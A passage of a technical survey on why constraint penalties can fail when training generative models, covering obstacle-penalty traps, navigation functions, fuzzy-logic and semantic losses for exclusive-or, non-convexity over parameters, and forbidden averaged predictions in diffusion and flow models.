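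Three overlapping discs can create a trap even with equal weights. Suppose their centres are at equal angles around the origin, each 1.1 away from it, and every disc has a radius of 1.2. The discs then cover the whole triangle between their centres. The origin is 0.1 deep in each disc, so the penalty there is 0.3, while the penalty on the triangle's sides is at least 0.49. A sample that starts at the origin and moves downhill in small steps can't cross the sides, so it never reaches a valid point. With a radius of 1.05, the discs would leave a small valid hole in the middle, and the same slopes would lead the sample into it.

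### Repulsion in free space

In an appendix, Baheri proposes another mechanism, in which the gradients from several obstacles cancel in the free space between them. Hinge penalties are flat outside their obstacles, so they have no gradients there to cancel. Baheri's remark is also mainly about the correction applied during sampling, which reduced the obstacle violation rate to 0.7 per cent.

Cancellation does occur when the repulsion reaches beyond the obstacle, a problem long known in robotics. An artificial potential field guides a robot by combining a potential that attracts it to its destination with others that repel it from obstacles. The robot moves in the direction that lowers the total potential fastest. *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces* (Rimon and Koditschek, 1990) describes "well known and frequent failures" in which local minima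 trap the robot away from its destination.

For example, suppose a steady force of strength 1 pulls a robot to the right, and two obstacles at (0, 1) and (0, −1) repel it. At a point (a, b), let the potential be

U(a, b) = −a + 2e^(−a² − (b − 1)²) + 2e^(−a² − (b + 1)²)

A robot that comes from the far left along the line b = 0 heads for the gap between the obstacles. It stops at about a = −1.07, where the repulsion from both obstacles balances the pull. A small step up or down brings it closer to one obstacle, which pushes it back, so this is a true local minimum. If the obstacles were discs of radius 0.9 with hinge penalties, the robot would pass through the gap.

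Rimon and Koditschek avoid such minima with a navigation function, a smooth potential whose only minimum is at the destination and whose highest value is on the boundary of the free space. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) defines the function so that all its other critical points, where the slope is zero, are saddles. A saddle is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others, so a robot stops there only if it starts on a path that leads exactly to it.

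A topological result, the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, gives the number of saddles. In a bounded region of the plane with M separate obstacles, a potential that is highest on the boundary and has no degenerate critical points satisfies

minima − saddles + maxima = 1 − M

With one minimum and no interior maximum, there are exactly M saddles. Interior maxima would require more, so there is always at least one saddle per obstacle. This is why Rimon and Koditschek guarantee success only from "almost all" starting positions. They note that no smooth controller with a fixed rule can do better.

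Adding obstacles therefore adds saddles but does not force any local minima. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, construct navigation functions for a ball-shaped space with any finite number of separate ball-shaped obstacles. *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles* (2016) proves that a standard formula gives a navigation function for round obstacles of any size and placement if one tuning constant is large enough and the attraction depends only on distance from the goal. When the attraction is steeper in some directions than in others, a local minimum can form behind an obstacle.

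Some training penalties keep a slope even where the rule is satisfied. Flinkow and colleagues choose such a slope deliberately, because it helps a search algorithm find violations near a valid point. Between two parallel walls, their loss is lowest in the middle of the corridor, so the penalty pulls valid samples toward the middle. This doesn't trap them in a forbidden region, but it can reduce fidelity by moving them away from any data near the walls.

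### Exclusive-or in fuzzy logic

Some generators produce discrete objects, such as game levels or molecules, by outputting a probability for each yes-or-no feature. The simplest rule with separate valid outputs is exclusive-or, which requires exactly one of two features. Its valid outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Fuzzy logics turn such rules into losses by replacing true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The loss is 1 minus the truth of the whole rule. In Łukasiewicz logic, "not u" has truth 1 − u, and the other operations are

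u and v: max(0, u + v − 1)

u or v: min(1, u + v)

Exclusive-or has two standard forms. The first is an "and" of "or"s, "(x or y) and (not x or not y)". At x = y = 0.5, each "or" has truth 1, so the whole rule has truth 1. The second is an "or" of "and"s, "(x and not y) or (not x and y)". At the same point, each "and" has truth 0, so the whole rule has truth 0. If x and y are the probabilities of two independent features, the probability of getting exactly one is 0.5 whichever form we use.

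Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*, use this example to argue against fuzzy penalties for GANs. The two losses simplify to

"and" of "or"s: |x + y − 1|

"or" of "and"s: 1 − |x − y|

Suppose the rule requires each sample to have exactly one of two features, and the generator produces them independently with probabilities x = 0.9 and y = 0.8. At this start, 26 per cent of samples satisfy the rule. Gradient descent on the loss |x + y − 1| lowers both probabilities equally until it reaches (0.55, 0.45), where the loss is zero but 49.5 per cent of samples still break the rule. From the same start, descent on 1 − |x − y| raises x and lowers y until it reaches (1, 0), where every sample is valid.

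The disagreement depends on which logic is used. For truth values u and v, Gödel logic uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", while product logic uses uv for "and" and u + v − uv for "or".

| Truth of exclusive-or at (0.5, 0.5) | "And" of "or"s | "Or" of "and"s |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.5625 | 0.4375 |
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Di Liello and colleagues instead use the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the rule. They calculate this probability by adding up the probabilities of all the valid combinations of features, so two formulas that allow the same combinations give the same loss. The number of valid combinations can grow exponentially with the number of features, so they first compile the rule into a compact circuit.

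A loss that does not depend on how the rule is worded can still be hard to train with. For exclusive-or, the semantic loss has zero gradient at (0.5, 0.5), which is a saddle point. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) finds similarities between the semantic loss and product logic, and suggests that they share many practical problems.

Training with fuzzy logic can also stall on a convex rule. Fischer and colleagues give the example of requiring two numbers to equal 1, which leaves a single valid point. At (0.2, 0.2), the Łukasiewicz "and" has truth value max(0, 0.2 + 0.2 − 1) = 0, and it remains 0 after any small step, so gradient descent can't start. DL2 instead uses the loss |x − 1| + |y − 1|, which slopes towards the solution from everywhere.

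### Comparisons of logics in training

These differences matter in experiments with neural networks that classify images. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) trained a network to recognise German traffic signs. They divided the signs into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs, and required the network to give each group a total probability of at most 0.02 or at least 0.98.

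For each group, this rule leaves two separate valid intervals. The researchers tested the rule by searching for small changes to the images that would make the network break it. The network passed on 63.6 per cent of the test images without a penalty. It passed on 88.6 per cent with DL2 and 94.2 per cent with Łukasiewicz logic, while recognition accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In the forbidden interval, the DL2 loss for one group with total probability q is (q − 0.02)(0.98 − q), which has a single hump and therefore no dip where training could get stuck.

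A rule of the form "if A, then B" caused more trouble, because a network can satisfy it by making A false. Flinkow and colleagues trained another classifier on rules such as "if the image has at least a 10 per cent probability of being a cat, then dog must be at least as likely as frog". With five of the eight logics, the network satisfied the rules on more than 99 per cent of randomly altered images, but its recognition accuracy fell from 63 per cent to between 13 and 19 per cent. It had learned to give "cat" a low probability even for pictures of cats. Training had reached the valid set rather than stopping at a spurious minimum, but the solution it found there made the classifier almost useless.

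The 2026 comparison by Flinkow and colleagues includes a rule made of exclusive-ors. A classifier looks at a picture of a die and predicts which faces are visible. It must predict exactly one face from each of the three opposite pairs, which leaves 8 valid combinations out of 64. Flinkow and colleagues measured success by searching for small image changes that broke the rule, and by running a formal verifier, which tries to prove that no change within a given size can break it. They averaged both measures over five training runs.

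| Training | Passed the search (%) | Proved to obey the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| DL2 | 90.0 | 3.2 |
| Gödel | 85.8 | 2.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.2 | 5.9 |
| Product | 92.2 | 3.4 |
| Smooth logic of Flinkow and colleagues | 51.5 | 14.7 |

By the stricter measure, DL2 and the fuzzy logics did no better than training without a penalty. Their high scores on the search are misleading, probably because the search follows the gradient of the loss, which disappears in these logics once the rule holds. The smooth logic did best, but its standard deviation across runs was 10.3 points, so even its advantage over no penalty is uncertain.

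Writing the rule as an "and" of "or"s may have contributed to the poor result for Łukasiewicz logic. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gödel logic treats both forms of exclusive-or the same way and did no better.

Separate valid outputs may also have made the rule harder to learn. On clothing pictures, Flinkow and colleagues required the score for the correct item to be at least as high as the score for every type of footwear, and the reverse for footwear. The valid scores for each picture then form a convex set, and the verifier proved that the network trained with the smooth logic satisfied the rule in 87.2 per cent of cases. But the two tests also used different pictures and allowed changes of different sizes, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the rule's shape.

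## Why a loss that is convex over distributions is not convex over parameters

A sample that is free to move on its own can always leave a forbidden region by reducing its distance to the valid set. But a generative model produces all its samples with one set of parameters, so a change that moves one sample usually moves others too. This can create traps that don't exist for a single sample, even when the forbidden regions don't overlap.

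### The expected penalty is linear in the distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces the output x. The expected penalty is

E[ℓ] = Σ p(x)·ℓ(x)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outputs. The violations ℓ(x) are fixed numbers, so the expected penalty is linear in p. If half the samples come from one distribution and half from another, the average violation is exactly halfway between the two. This holds for any violation function, however many forbidden regions there are and whatever their shape.

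A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two points is never higher than the same mixture of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, because a straight step towards the best point always lowers the value. A linear function is convex, and so is the squared MMD as a function of p. If training could adjust the probability of every output directly, the problem would therefore be convex. Training could take probability away from the middle of an obstacle and add it to a valid point far away, without moving it through the space between.

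A neural network can't do this. It assigns an output to each noise point, and its parameters can only move those outputs continuously.

### Averaging two generators

*On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints* (De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues, 2024) shows with a two-point example that averaging two generators is different from mixing their distributions. Suppose the noise is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the data are 0 or 3 with equal probability. One perfect generator sends −1 to 0 and 1 to 3. Another sends −1 to 3 and 1 to 0. Their average sends both noise points to 1.5. If values strictly between 0 and 3 are forbidden, both generators satisfy the constraint, but every output of their average violates it.

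De Lara and colleagues prove that this is typical. As long as the data have a finite average squared length, the set of maps that carry the noise distribution exactly to the data distribution is empty, contains a single map, or is non-convex. (Maps that differ only with probability zero count as one.) A short calculation shows why. If f and g are two such maps, then

E‖(f + g)/2‖² = E‖data‖² − ¼·E‖f − g‖²

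A map is perfect if it turns the noise into exactly the data distribution. If f and g are two different perfect maps, the outputs of their average have a smaller mean squared length than the data, so the average is not perfect. With Gaussian noise and data that are not all identical, there are infinitely many perfect maps, so in practice the set of perfect maps is never convex.

This matters because no convex loss can be zero on a non-convex set and nowhere else. If a convex loss is zero at f and at g, its value at their average is at most zero, and since a loss can't be negative, it must be zero there too. Any loss that is zero only when a generator reproduces the data is therefore non-convex as a function of the generator. De Lara and colleagues point out that the convergence proof in the original GAN paper avoids this problem by treating the distribution itself as the variable being optimised.

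Flow matching is a partial exception to this result. Its data loss is quadratic, and therefore convex, in the network's velocity v. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the loss is minimized by one particular velocity field rather than by every map that reproduces the data.

Adding a penalty can destroy this convexity, and whether it does depends partly on the shape of the forbidden region. The predicted endpoint x_t + (1−t)·v(x_t, t) is linear in v. With a half-plane rule, the hinge penalty is convex in the endpoint, so the combined loss is still convex in v. With a disc obstacle, one velocity can put the endpoint to the left of the disc and another to the right, while their average puts it inside. No penalty that is zero exactly on valid endpoints can then be convex in v. If the penalty applies to the finished sample instead, convexity can fail even for a half-plane, because the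 sample depends on v through many successive steps.

The step from functions to parameters removes convexity again. In a network that computes G(z) = a·b·z, the parameters (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same function, but their average, (0, 0), sends every input to zero. Every useful neural network has symmetries of this kind, with or without a penalty. Non-convexity in the parameters can't by itself explain why a penalty fails, since ordinary training often succeeds despite it.

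### Independent outputs and the semantic loss

The same loss of convexity occurs with discrete outputs. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study networks trained to obey logical rules. Their main example is a network that takes a traffic light as input and outputs a probability r that the red light is on and a probability g that the green light is on. The rule is that the two lights can't both be on.

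If the network could assign any probability to each of the four combinations, the probability of obeying the rule would be 1 minus the probability of "both on". This is linear, and the semantic loss, its negative logarithm, is convex. But most such systems treat the outputs as independent for a given picture, which makes the semantic loss

−log(1 − r·g)

The probability that both lights are on is rg, which is zero only if r = 0 or g = 0. At (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), the rule is never broken, but at their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4), both lights are on with probability 0.16. The network also can't represent being certain that exactly one light is on but unsure which. Setting r = g = 0.5 gives a 25 per cent chance of breaking the rule.

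Van Krieken and colleagues describe the solutions for any rule in terms of implicants. An implicant is an assignment of values to some features that guarantees the rule holds, whatever values the other features take. For example, "red is off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule. Independent outputs never break a rule if and only if the features they set with certainty form an implicant. The set of solutions is convex only if the rule fixes certain features and leaves the rest free.

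Two valid combinations are linked if a single implicant allows both. The solutions are connected exactly when these links lead from every valid combination to every other. For the traffic light, "both off" links to "only red" and to "only green", so the solutions form one piece. Exclusive-or has two valid combinations with no link between them, so its solutions form two separate pieces.

MNIST Addition, a standard test for these systems, has the same problem on a larger scale. The network receives pictures of two handwritten digits, and the training data give only their sum. Each picture has ten yes-or-no features, one for each possible digit, and exactly one of the ten must be true. If the sum is 8, the valid pairs run from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0, and going from 3 + 5 to 4 + 4 means changing four features at once. Leaving any feature open would allow a picture to have two digits or none, so every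 implicant fixes all 20 features and the nine solutions are isolated points.

All nine points have zero loss, so none of them is a spurious minimum, although Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that such losses are difficult to optimise. The semantic loss for a single input has no spurious minima in the space of independent output probabilities. The probability of obeying the rule is linear in each output while the others stay fixed, so its value at any point is the average of its values at the corners of a small box centred on that point. This probability therefore can't have an isolated peak inside the cube of possible outputs or inside one of its faces. Any peak must be flat all the way to a corner of the cube, where every output is certain and the probability of obeying the rule is 0 or 1. The loss is infinite when that probability is 0, so every minimum has probability 1 and zero loss.

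The main risk is that the network settles on the wrong valid combination and can't reach the right one without the loss first increasing. For a generator, this would reduce fidelity but not validity.

Van Krieken and colleagues stress that their results concern the space of probabilities, not the network's parameters. A network uses the same parameters for many inputs, which could block some paths between solutions and open others. A generator also receives noise, so it can output (1, 0) for some noise points and (0, 1) for others, even if its features are independent given any single noise point.

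The 2024 paper also proves that mixing just two independent distributions connects all the solutions. With exclusive-or, for example, the model can start with all its weight on a component at (1, 0). The other component has no weight, so it can move to (0, 1) without affecting the loss. The model can then gradually shift weight from the first component to the second while still satisfying the rule.

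### The dispute over independence

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue that the 2024 paper is wrong about the cause. They built a version of the traffic-light problem from handwritten digits, with a 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off. The training labels showed only whether a pair of pictures obeyed the rule. Two networks with independent outputs, one for each light, learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly.

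When Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires removed the pairs that broke the rule, the networks instead output "both off" for every pair, even when both lights were on. The researchers conclude that the 2024 paper had studied a truncated semantic loss, and that the bias comes from leaving out negative examples.

They also tested a single network that gave a probability to each of the four combinations, and so did not assume independence. It did worse. One of the three valid combinations received most of the probability for every valid input. This winner-take-all effect occurs because each training step raises a valid combination's score in proportion to its current probability, so any initial lead grows. The loss is convex over distributions, but training acts on the scores, so which combination ends up with most of the probability is still arbitrary.

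Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the traffic-light test is too easy. If a pair breaks the rule, both pictures must show a 1, so the network learns what a 1 looks like directly from the negative examples. They used exclusive-or instead, where the label records only whether the two digits differ, so swapping all the 0s and 1s leaves every label correct. In all 20 of their training runs with independent outputs, the network learned to predict the labels, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits with high confidence.

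A network that could represent dependence avoided this overconfidence when van Krieken and colleagues trained it to give equal probability to all valid combinations. Its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was about 7 percentage points, compared with 55 for independent outputs. But the ability to represent dependence was not enough by itself, because the same network trained with the ordinary semantic loss had a calibration error of 45 points, and on the traffic-light problem it identified only 69 per cent of the digits correctly.

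The theorems about independent outputs therefore still hold, but they apply to fewer systems than the 2024 paper suggests. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes independence as a modelling choice whose limits matter only where a system imposes it. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents one way to avoid those limits. Its model treats the features as independent within each denoising step, but each step depends on the features already chosen, so the final features can depend on one another.

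A training penalty on a generator resembles the truncated loss, since it rewards valid outputs without labelled negative examples. A generator that always produced "both off" would satisfy the penalty perfectly. But Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires note that a loss that only supplements another doesn't have to determine by itself which valid output the model produces. The data loss can do that. This doesn't explain why Baheri's violation rate rose, because the failures in this dispute produce the wrong valid answer rather than an invalid one.

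### Few samples carry a gradient

Only samples that break the rule contribute to the gradient of a hinge penalty. Baheri trained with batches of 256, and without a penalty 1.7 per cent of samples landed in an obstacle. If the penalty acts on finished samples, the expected number that carry any gradient is

256 × 0.017 ≈ 4.4

The other 252 or so samples add nothing to the penalty. About one batch in 80 contains no violations. If violations are spread evenly over the three discs, each disc has none in 23 per cent of batches, and fewer than half of batches contain a violation in every disc. The penalty at each step therefore depends only on the discs that have violations in that batch.

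The signal also weakens as training succeeds. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, 77 per cent of batches would have no violations. In *Integration Matters*, Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026) observe the same problem in diffusion models trained with a penalty on finished samples. They compensate by increasing the penalty's weight as violations become rarer.

Penalties on predicted endpoints can have an even weaker signal. Liang and colleagues evaluated one-step predictions in a model of bouncing balls that must not overlap. When they started from training examples with a little noise added, the predicted balls almost never overlapped, so the penalty was close to zero. When they started from points the model had reached during generation, at the same noise level, overlaps persisted. A penalty evaluated only on noised training data would therefore miss many of the violations that occur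 during generation.

A sparse gradient is noisy but correct on average, and at the original violation rate, 8,000 training steps like Baheri's would include about 35,000 violations. Violations were even rarer in Huan and colleagues' two-box experiment, at about 1.2 in every 256 samples, yet the penalty removed nearly all of them. Sparsity can slow training or make results vary more between runs, but it does not make failure inevitable.

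### Samples that share parameters

A more serious problem can arise when samples need to move in different directions. Let g_i be the gradient of sample i's penalty with respect to the parameters. A small training step of size η that reduces only sample j's penalty changes sample i's penalty by about

−η·(g_i · g_j)

If the product g_i · g_j is negative, moving j towards the valid set pushes i deeper into a forbidden region. If it is zero, the two samples don't affect each other.

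A simple example is a model with one parameter, x, that places half its samples at x and half at x + 8. Suppose two walls fill the intervals from 0 to 3 and from 10 to 13. When x = 2.5, the samples are at 2.5 and 10.5. The nearest way out is to the right for the first and to the left for the second, so their gradients cancel.

The combined penalty as a function of x has the same shape as the penalty for a single sample in the overlapping intervals (0, 3) and (2, 5). It is flat between x = 2 and x = 3. If samples at x are twice as common as samples at x + 8, the plateau becomes a strict spurious minimum at x = 3, where a third of all samples are still inside a wall, even though moving to x = 5 would make every sample valid. The two separate regions behave like overlapping ones because the samples share a parameter. The same can happen in the plane, where three samples in three separate discs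 can reproduce the trap formed by three overlapping discs.

This is a possible mechanism for Baheri's explanation, but it can also occur with a single forbidden region. Two samples at 0.5 and 2.5 inside one wall from 0 to 3 need to move in opposite directions, and they produce the same plateau if they can only move together. In a real network, samples from similar noise points tend to move together because the output changes smoothly with the input. Opposing pushes might therefore interfere more within one region than between distant ones.

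When samples share parameters, the violation rate can also rise while the penalty falls. Suppose a wall fills the interval from 0 to 3, with one sample inside at 2 and two valid samples just outside at −0.05. Changing the model's one parameter moves all three in the same direction, the sample at 2 four times as fast as the others. Gradient descent moves them to the right and stops when the sample that started at 2 reaches 3. The other two are then inside the wall at 0.2. The total depth has fallen from 1 to 0.4, but the number of violations has risen from one to two. Moving far enough to the left would make all three samples valid, but the penalty would rise first. The penalised model in Baheri's obstacle test only partly matches this example. It had more violations, and they were shallower on average, but its total depth rose slightly.

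These examples exaggerate the problem, because their samples can move in only one way. Baheri's network has at least 17,000 parameters and can move different samples much more independently. Kunkel and colleagues analyse a very restricted flow-matching model, in which the generated distribution has a fixed shape and only its location is learned. They show that a penalty can reduce fidelity even when the valid set is flat and the whole problem is convex. The penalty makes the learned location less sensitive to the particular training examples, but it can also bias it. More data reduces the sensitivity but not the bias, so with enough data, a fixed-weight penalty that adds any bias does more harm than good. In a more flexible model, with learned coefficients on fixed features, they prove that a small enough penalty weight always improves fidelity.

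### Measured conflicts between gradients

Researchers usually measure conflict by the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which is negative when the gradients point in broadly opposite directions. *AlphaFlow* (2025) reports strong conflict between two terms of the loss in MeanFlow, a variant of flow matching designed to generate samples in one step. The cosine between their gradients was typically below −0.4 during training. *Riemannian MeanFlow for One-Step Generation on Manifolds* (2026) found that the cosine between the gradients of two loss terms was often negative on maps of natural disasters. A training method that reduces conflict helped more on floods, where the average cosine was more negative, than on volcanoes.

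Similar problems occur in physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equations of a physical system. *Architecture–Optimization Co-Design for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the conflict to several conditions acting on the same parameters at different sets of points, much as penalties for different obstacles would. *Finite basis physics-informed neural networks with hard constraints for viscous fluid flow* (2026) studies flow through a domain with many holes, where the gradients became less aligned late in training, after training had already made the changes that improved every loss term at once. But the holes are obstacles to the fluid, not sets of forbidden outputs.

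These measurements all compare different terms of a loss, not the penalties for different forbidden regions, so it is still an inference that these penalties push a generator's parameters in opposing directions. This would be easy to test on Baheri's problem by computing the gradient of each disc's penalty separately and measuring the cosines between them. The batches would have to be much larger than 256, because with only one or two violations per disc the cosines would mostly reflect which samples happened to be drawn. A batch of 100,000 would contain about 1,700 violations at the original rate. The test could also compare samples on opposite sides of the same disc. If their gradients conflict as much as those from different discs, the difficulty of training with the penalty does not come from having several forbidden regions.

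## Penalties on averaged predictions in diffusion and flow models

Many training penalties for diffusion and flow models act on the model's prediction of the finished sample. For a perfectly trained model, this prediction is an average of valid samples, and when the valid set isn't convex, the average can be forbidden. The penalty then pulls a correct model away from the data. Samples that share parameters can also interfere with each other, but the averaging problem would remain even if the network's output could be optimized separately for every noisy point.

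### Where to evaluate the penalty

A penalty on the mixed training point x_t has no gradient with respect to the network's parameters, so the constraint has to be applied somewhere else in the loss. The table compares four options for a flow-matching network with velocity v, where Δt is the length of one generation step.

| Where the constraint enters | What the loss uses | How it affects the network | Extra work per training example |
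|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | x_t + Δt·v | gradient scaled by Δt | violation function and its slope |
| Predicted endpoint | x_t + (1−t)·v | gradient scaled by 1−t | violation function and its slope |
| Altered velocity target | x_1 − x_0 plus a correction | v must match a different target | slope of a constraint function at x_t |
| Finished sample | end of a simulated path | gradient builds up over all the steps | one network pass per step, and backpropagation through all of them |

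In *Aligning Diffusion Model with Problem Constraints for Trajectory Optimization*, Li and Beeson (2025) train a diffusion model with 500 noise levels to plan robot paths. The network predicts the noise in a corrupted path, the program removes one step's worth of it, and the penalty applies to the result. This avoids simulating the full generation process, but one step barely changes the path. If a flow-matching model took 500 equal steps, Δt would be 0.002. Halfway from noise to data, the penalty's gradient would then be 250 times smaller than at the predicted endpoint, for the same slope of the violation function. A larger weight can make up for the smaller gradient, but the path being penalized is still noisy and may break the rule even if the finished path would not.

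*DiffuSolve* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) penalises the predicted endpoint, which avoids backpropagation through many sampling steps. Early in training, this prediction can fall far outside the range of the data, so the researchers clip each coordinate to that range. A clipped coordinate doesn't respond to small changes in the network, so the penalty can't correct it until it comes back into range. They also divide the penalty by the index of the noise level, because predictions from noisier points are less reliable. They concede that theory may not justify this weighting, but they found it effective.

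Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ConFlow*, keep the ordinary squared error but change the velocity that the network has to match. Their training data include paths on which two robots collide. For those paths only, the target is

x_1 − x_0 + λ·∇C(x_t)

where C rises as the robots move apart. The correction doesn't depend on the network, but it does change which output minimises the loss. Write E[· | x_t] for the average over all the pairs of noise and data that could have produced x_t. The best velocity is then

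E[x_1 − x_0 | x_t] + λ·q·∇C(x_t)

where q is the probability that x_t came from a path with a collision. The network learns the ordinary velocity plus a push that separates the robots. Nothing in this loss checks whether the finished paths are valid.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two robots that swap places. Of 256 generated paths, 4 (1.6 per cent) had collisions, compared with 8 (3.1 per cent) for plain flow matching trained only on valid paths, a difference that could easily be chance. Their model also started from smoother noise, with the correct start and goal already in place. With ordinary Gaussian noise, its collision rate was 2.9 per cent, about the same as plain flow matching. When they trained their model on valid paths only, the correction was never active, and the rate was 4.3 per cent. The best evidence for the altered target is that plain flow matching had a rate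 of 5.5 per cent when its training data included paths with collisions. The correction seems to let a model use bad examples without copying them so often.

A penalty on the finished sample takes the most computation, but it is zero for a perfect model. Huan and colleagues use this penalty and also have a version for rules that can only be checked as met or broken. This version adds randomness to the flow to explore where the valid set lies.

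Some compromises need less computation. The main penalty that Kunkel and colleagues analyse is computed by following the model's own path from a noised training example to the end. *Physics vs Distributions* (2025) applies the network for several steps during training and reports smaller errors with no extra computation when the model generates samples. *PMosFM* (2026) points out that such methods move the physics calculations from generation to training.

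### When the average is forbidden

At a given noisy point x_t, let e be the network's predicted endpoint and m the average of all the data examples that x_t could have come from. The velocity is (e − x_t)/(1−t), so the data loss at this point is a constant plus

‖e − m‖²/(1−t)²

The minimum is at e = m. With a penalty on the predicted endpoint, the network minimises

‖e − m‖²/(1−t)² + λ·ℓ(e)

If the valid set is closed and convex, m is valid and ℓ(m) = 0. Setting e = m then minimises both terms, so the penalty doesn't change what a perfect network learns, though it can still correct an imperfect one. Kunkel and colleagues describe one such benefit for flat valid sets. In their version of flow matching, the training path ends at a data example plus a little noise, so generated samples lie slightly off the valid set. A small penalty removes part of that noise without changing the fit along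 the set.

If m lies inside a forbidden region, the data loss has zero slope at e = m but the penalty usually does not. Any positive weight then moves the best prediction away from m. A hinge penalty for a disc moves it directly away from the centre by

λ(1−t)²/2

or to the edge of the disc, if that is closer. A larger network or more data won't remove this shift, because it comes from the loss itself.

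The underlying problem is that the violation of an average is not the average violation:

ℓ(E[x_1 | x_t]) ≠ E[ℓ(x_1) | x_t]

Researchers call the difference Jensen's gap, after Jensen's inequality, under which the left side is never larger than the right for a convex function. When all the data are valid, the right side is zero, so a convex violation function gives zero on the left too. The hinge penalty for a disc obstacle is highest in the middle, so it is not convex and the left side can be positive.

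The same reasoning applies when the rule is an equation. If every valid sample satisfies a linear equation, their average does too. But a nonlinear equation usually defines a curved valid set, and averages of points on a curved set generally lie off it.

The conflict weakens towards the end of the path, where x_t contains little noise and the prediction averages over few possibilities. Many methods therefore give the penalty less weight at noisy points.

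### An example with two data points

Suppose every data example is either −1 or +1, the forbidden region is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and the noise is a standard Gaussian. A perfect model never generates a sample in the forbidden region.

If −1 and +1 are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the odds of +1 against −1 at a point x_t as e^(2t·x_t/(1−t)²). The predicted endpoint of a perfect model is therefore

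m = tanh(t·x_t/(1−t)²)

At t = 0.5 the averaged prediction is tanh(2x_t), which is forbidden when x_t is within about 0.27 of zero. About 27 per cent of training points at that time are in this range. The penalty applies to all of them, even though every sample the model would generate from them is valid. Because the example is symmetric, the penalty pushes as many predictions to the left as to the right, so each data value can keep its half of the samples.

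The balance changes when one value is more common. Suppose 70 per cent of the data are +1 and 30 per cent are −1. At t = 0, the perfect prediction is the mean of the data, 0.4, for every noise sample. With a hinge weight of 0.2, the network minimises

(e − 0.4)² + 0.2·(0.5 − e)

for e between 0 and 0.5, and the minimum is at e = 0.5. The penalty has moved the first guess towards the more common value for every noise sample, including those that should end at −1.

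Following the penalised velocities to t = 1 shows how the penalty changes finished samples. Paths can't cross on a line, so all the noise below some threshold ends at −1 and the rest ends at +1. Without a penalty, the threshold is −0.52, which puts the correct 30 per cent of samples at −1. With a constant penalty weight of 0.2, the threshold falls to about −0.58 and the share at −1 to about 28 per cent. As the weight grows without limit, the threshold approaches −0.92 and the share approaches 18 per cent. Every sample still ends at −1 or +1, so the violation rate stays at zero and the penalty harms only fidelity.

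This calculation assumes a network that can represent any velocity. With a large penalty weight, the best predicted endpoint jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 where the average changes sign. A real network will tend to smooth out the jump, and the resulting errors could send some samples into the forbidden interval. The averaging conflict could raise the violation rate in this way, but the effect depends on the network as well as the loss.

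A second step sharply reduces the conflict. If the values are again equally common, the one-step prediction from x_t = 0.2 at t = 0.5 is tanh(0.4) = 0.38, which is forbidden. If the model first moves to t = 0.75, it reaches 0.29, and the prediction from there is 0.998. The extra step reduces the share of training points at t = 0.5 that give a forbidden prediction from 27 per cent to about 3 per cent.

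Moving the prediction to the nearest valid point is less helpful. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026), whose method differs from that of the similarly titled paper by Huan and colleagues, does this before comparing the prediction with the data. According to the paper, when the rules are non-convex, a small change in the prediction can cause a large change in the corrected point. In the example, predictions of −0.01 and 0.01 move to −0.5 and 0.5. All predictions between 0 and 0.5 move to 0.5, so the loss is flat across that range.

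### The averages in Baheri's obstacle problem

If Baheri's code penalises predicted endpoints, the obstacle problem resembles the example with unequal shares. If the three modes are equally common, the mean of the data is (0.67, −0.33), which is 1.07 from the centre of the central obstacle and 0.13 inside its edge. A perfect model's first prediction is this forbidden point, whatever noise it starts from.

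The push away from the obstacle's centre happens to point almost straight at the lower-right mode, at (2.0, −1.5), so the penalty would favour this mode early on for every noise sample. Baheri's weight is zero at t = 0 but rises fast enough that, with λ_max = 10 (a value from the half-plane test), the penalty could move a guess by up to 0.74 at t = 1/3.

On the ring, the averages are deeper inside the forbidden region. If the data cover the ring evenly, the first guess is the centre of the hole, 1.5 from the nearest valid point. Later guesses move off the centre in the direction of x_t, and the penalty pushes them further in that direction. Because the problem is symmetric, no part of the ring gains samples at the expense of another.

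This could explain why the fidelity score got worse with the obstacles but not with the ring, if those differences are real. If the explanation is right, the penalised obstacle model should put more than a third of its samples near the lower-right mode, which is easy to check. The extra violations would still need another cause, such as a network that can't fit the distorted velocities accurately.

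### Penalties from physical equations

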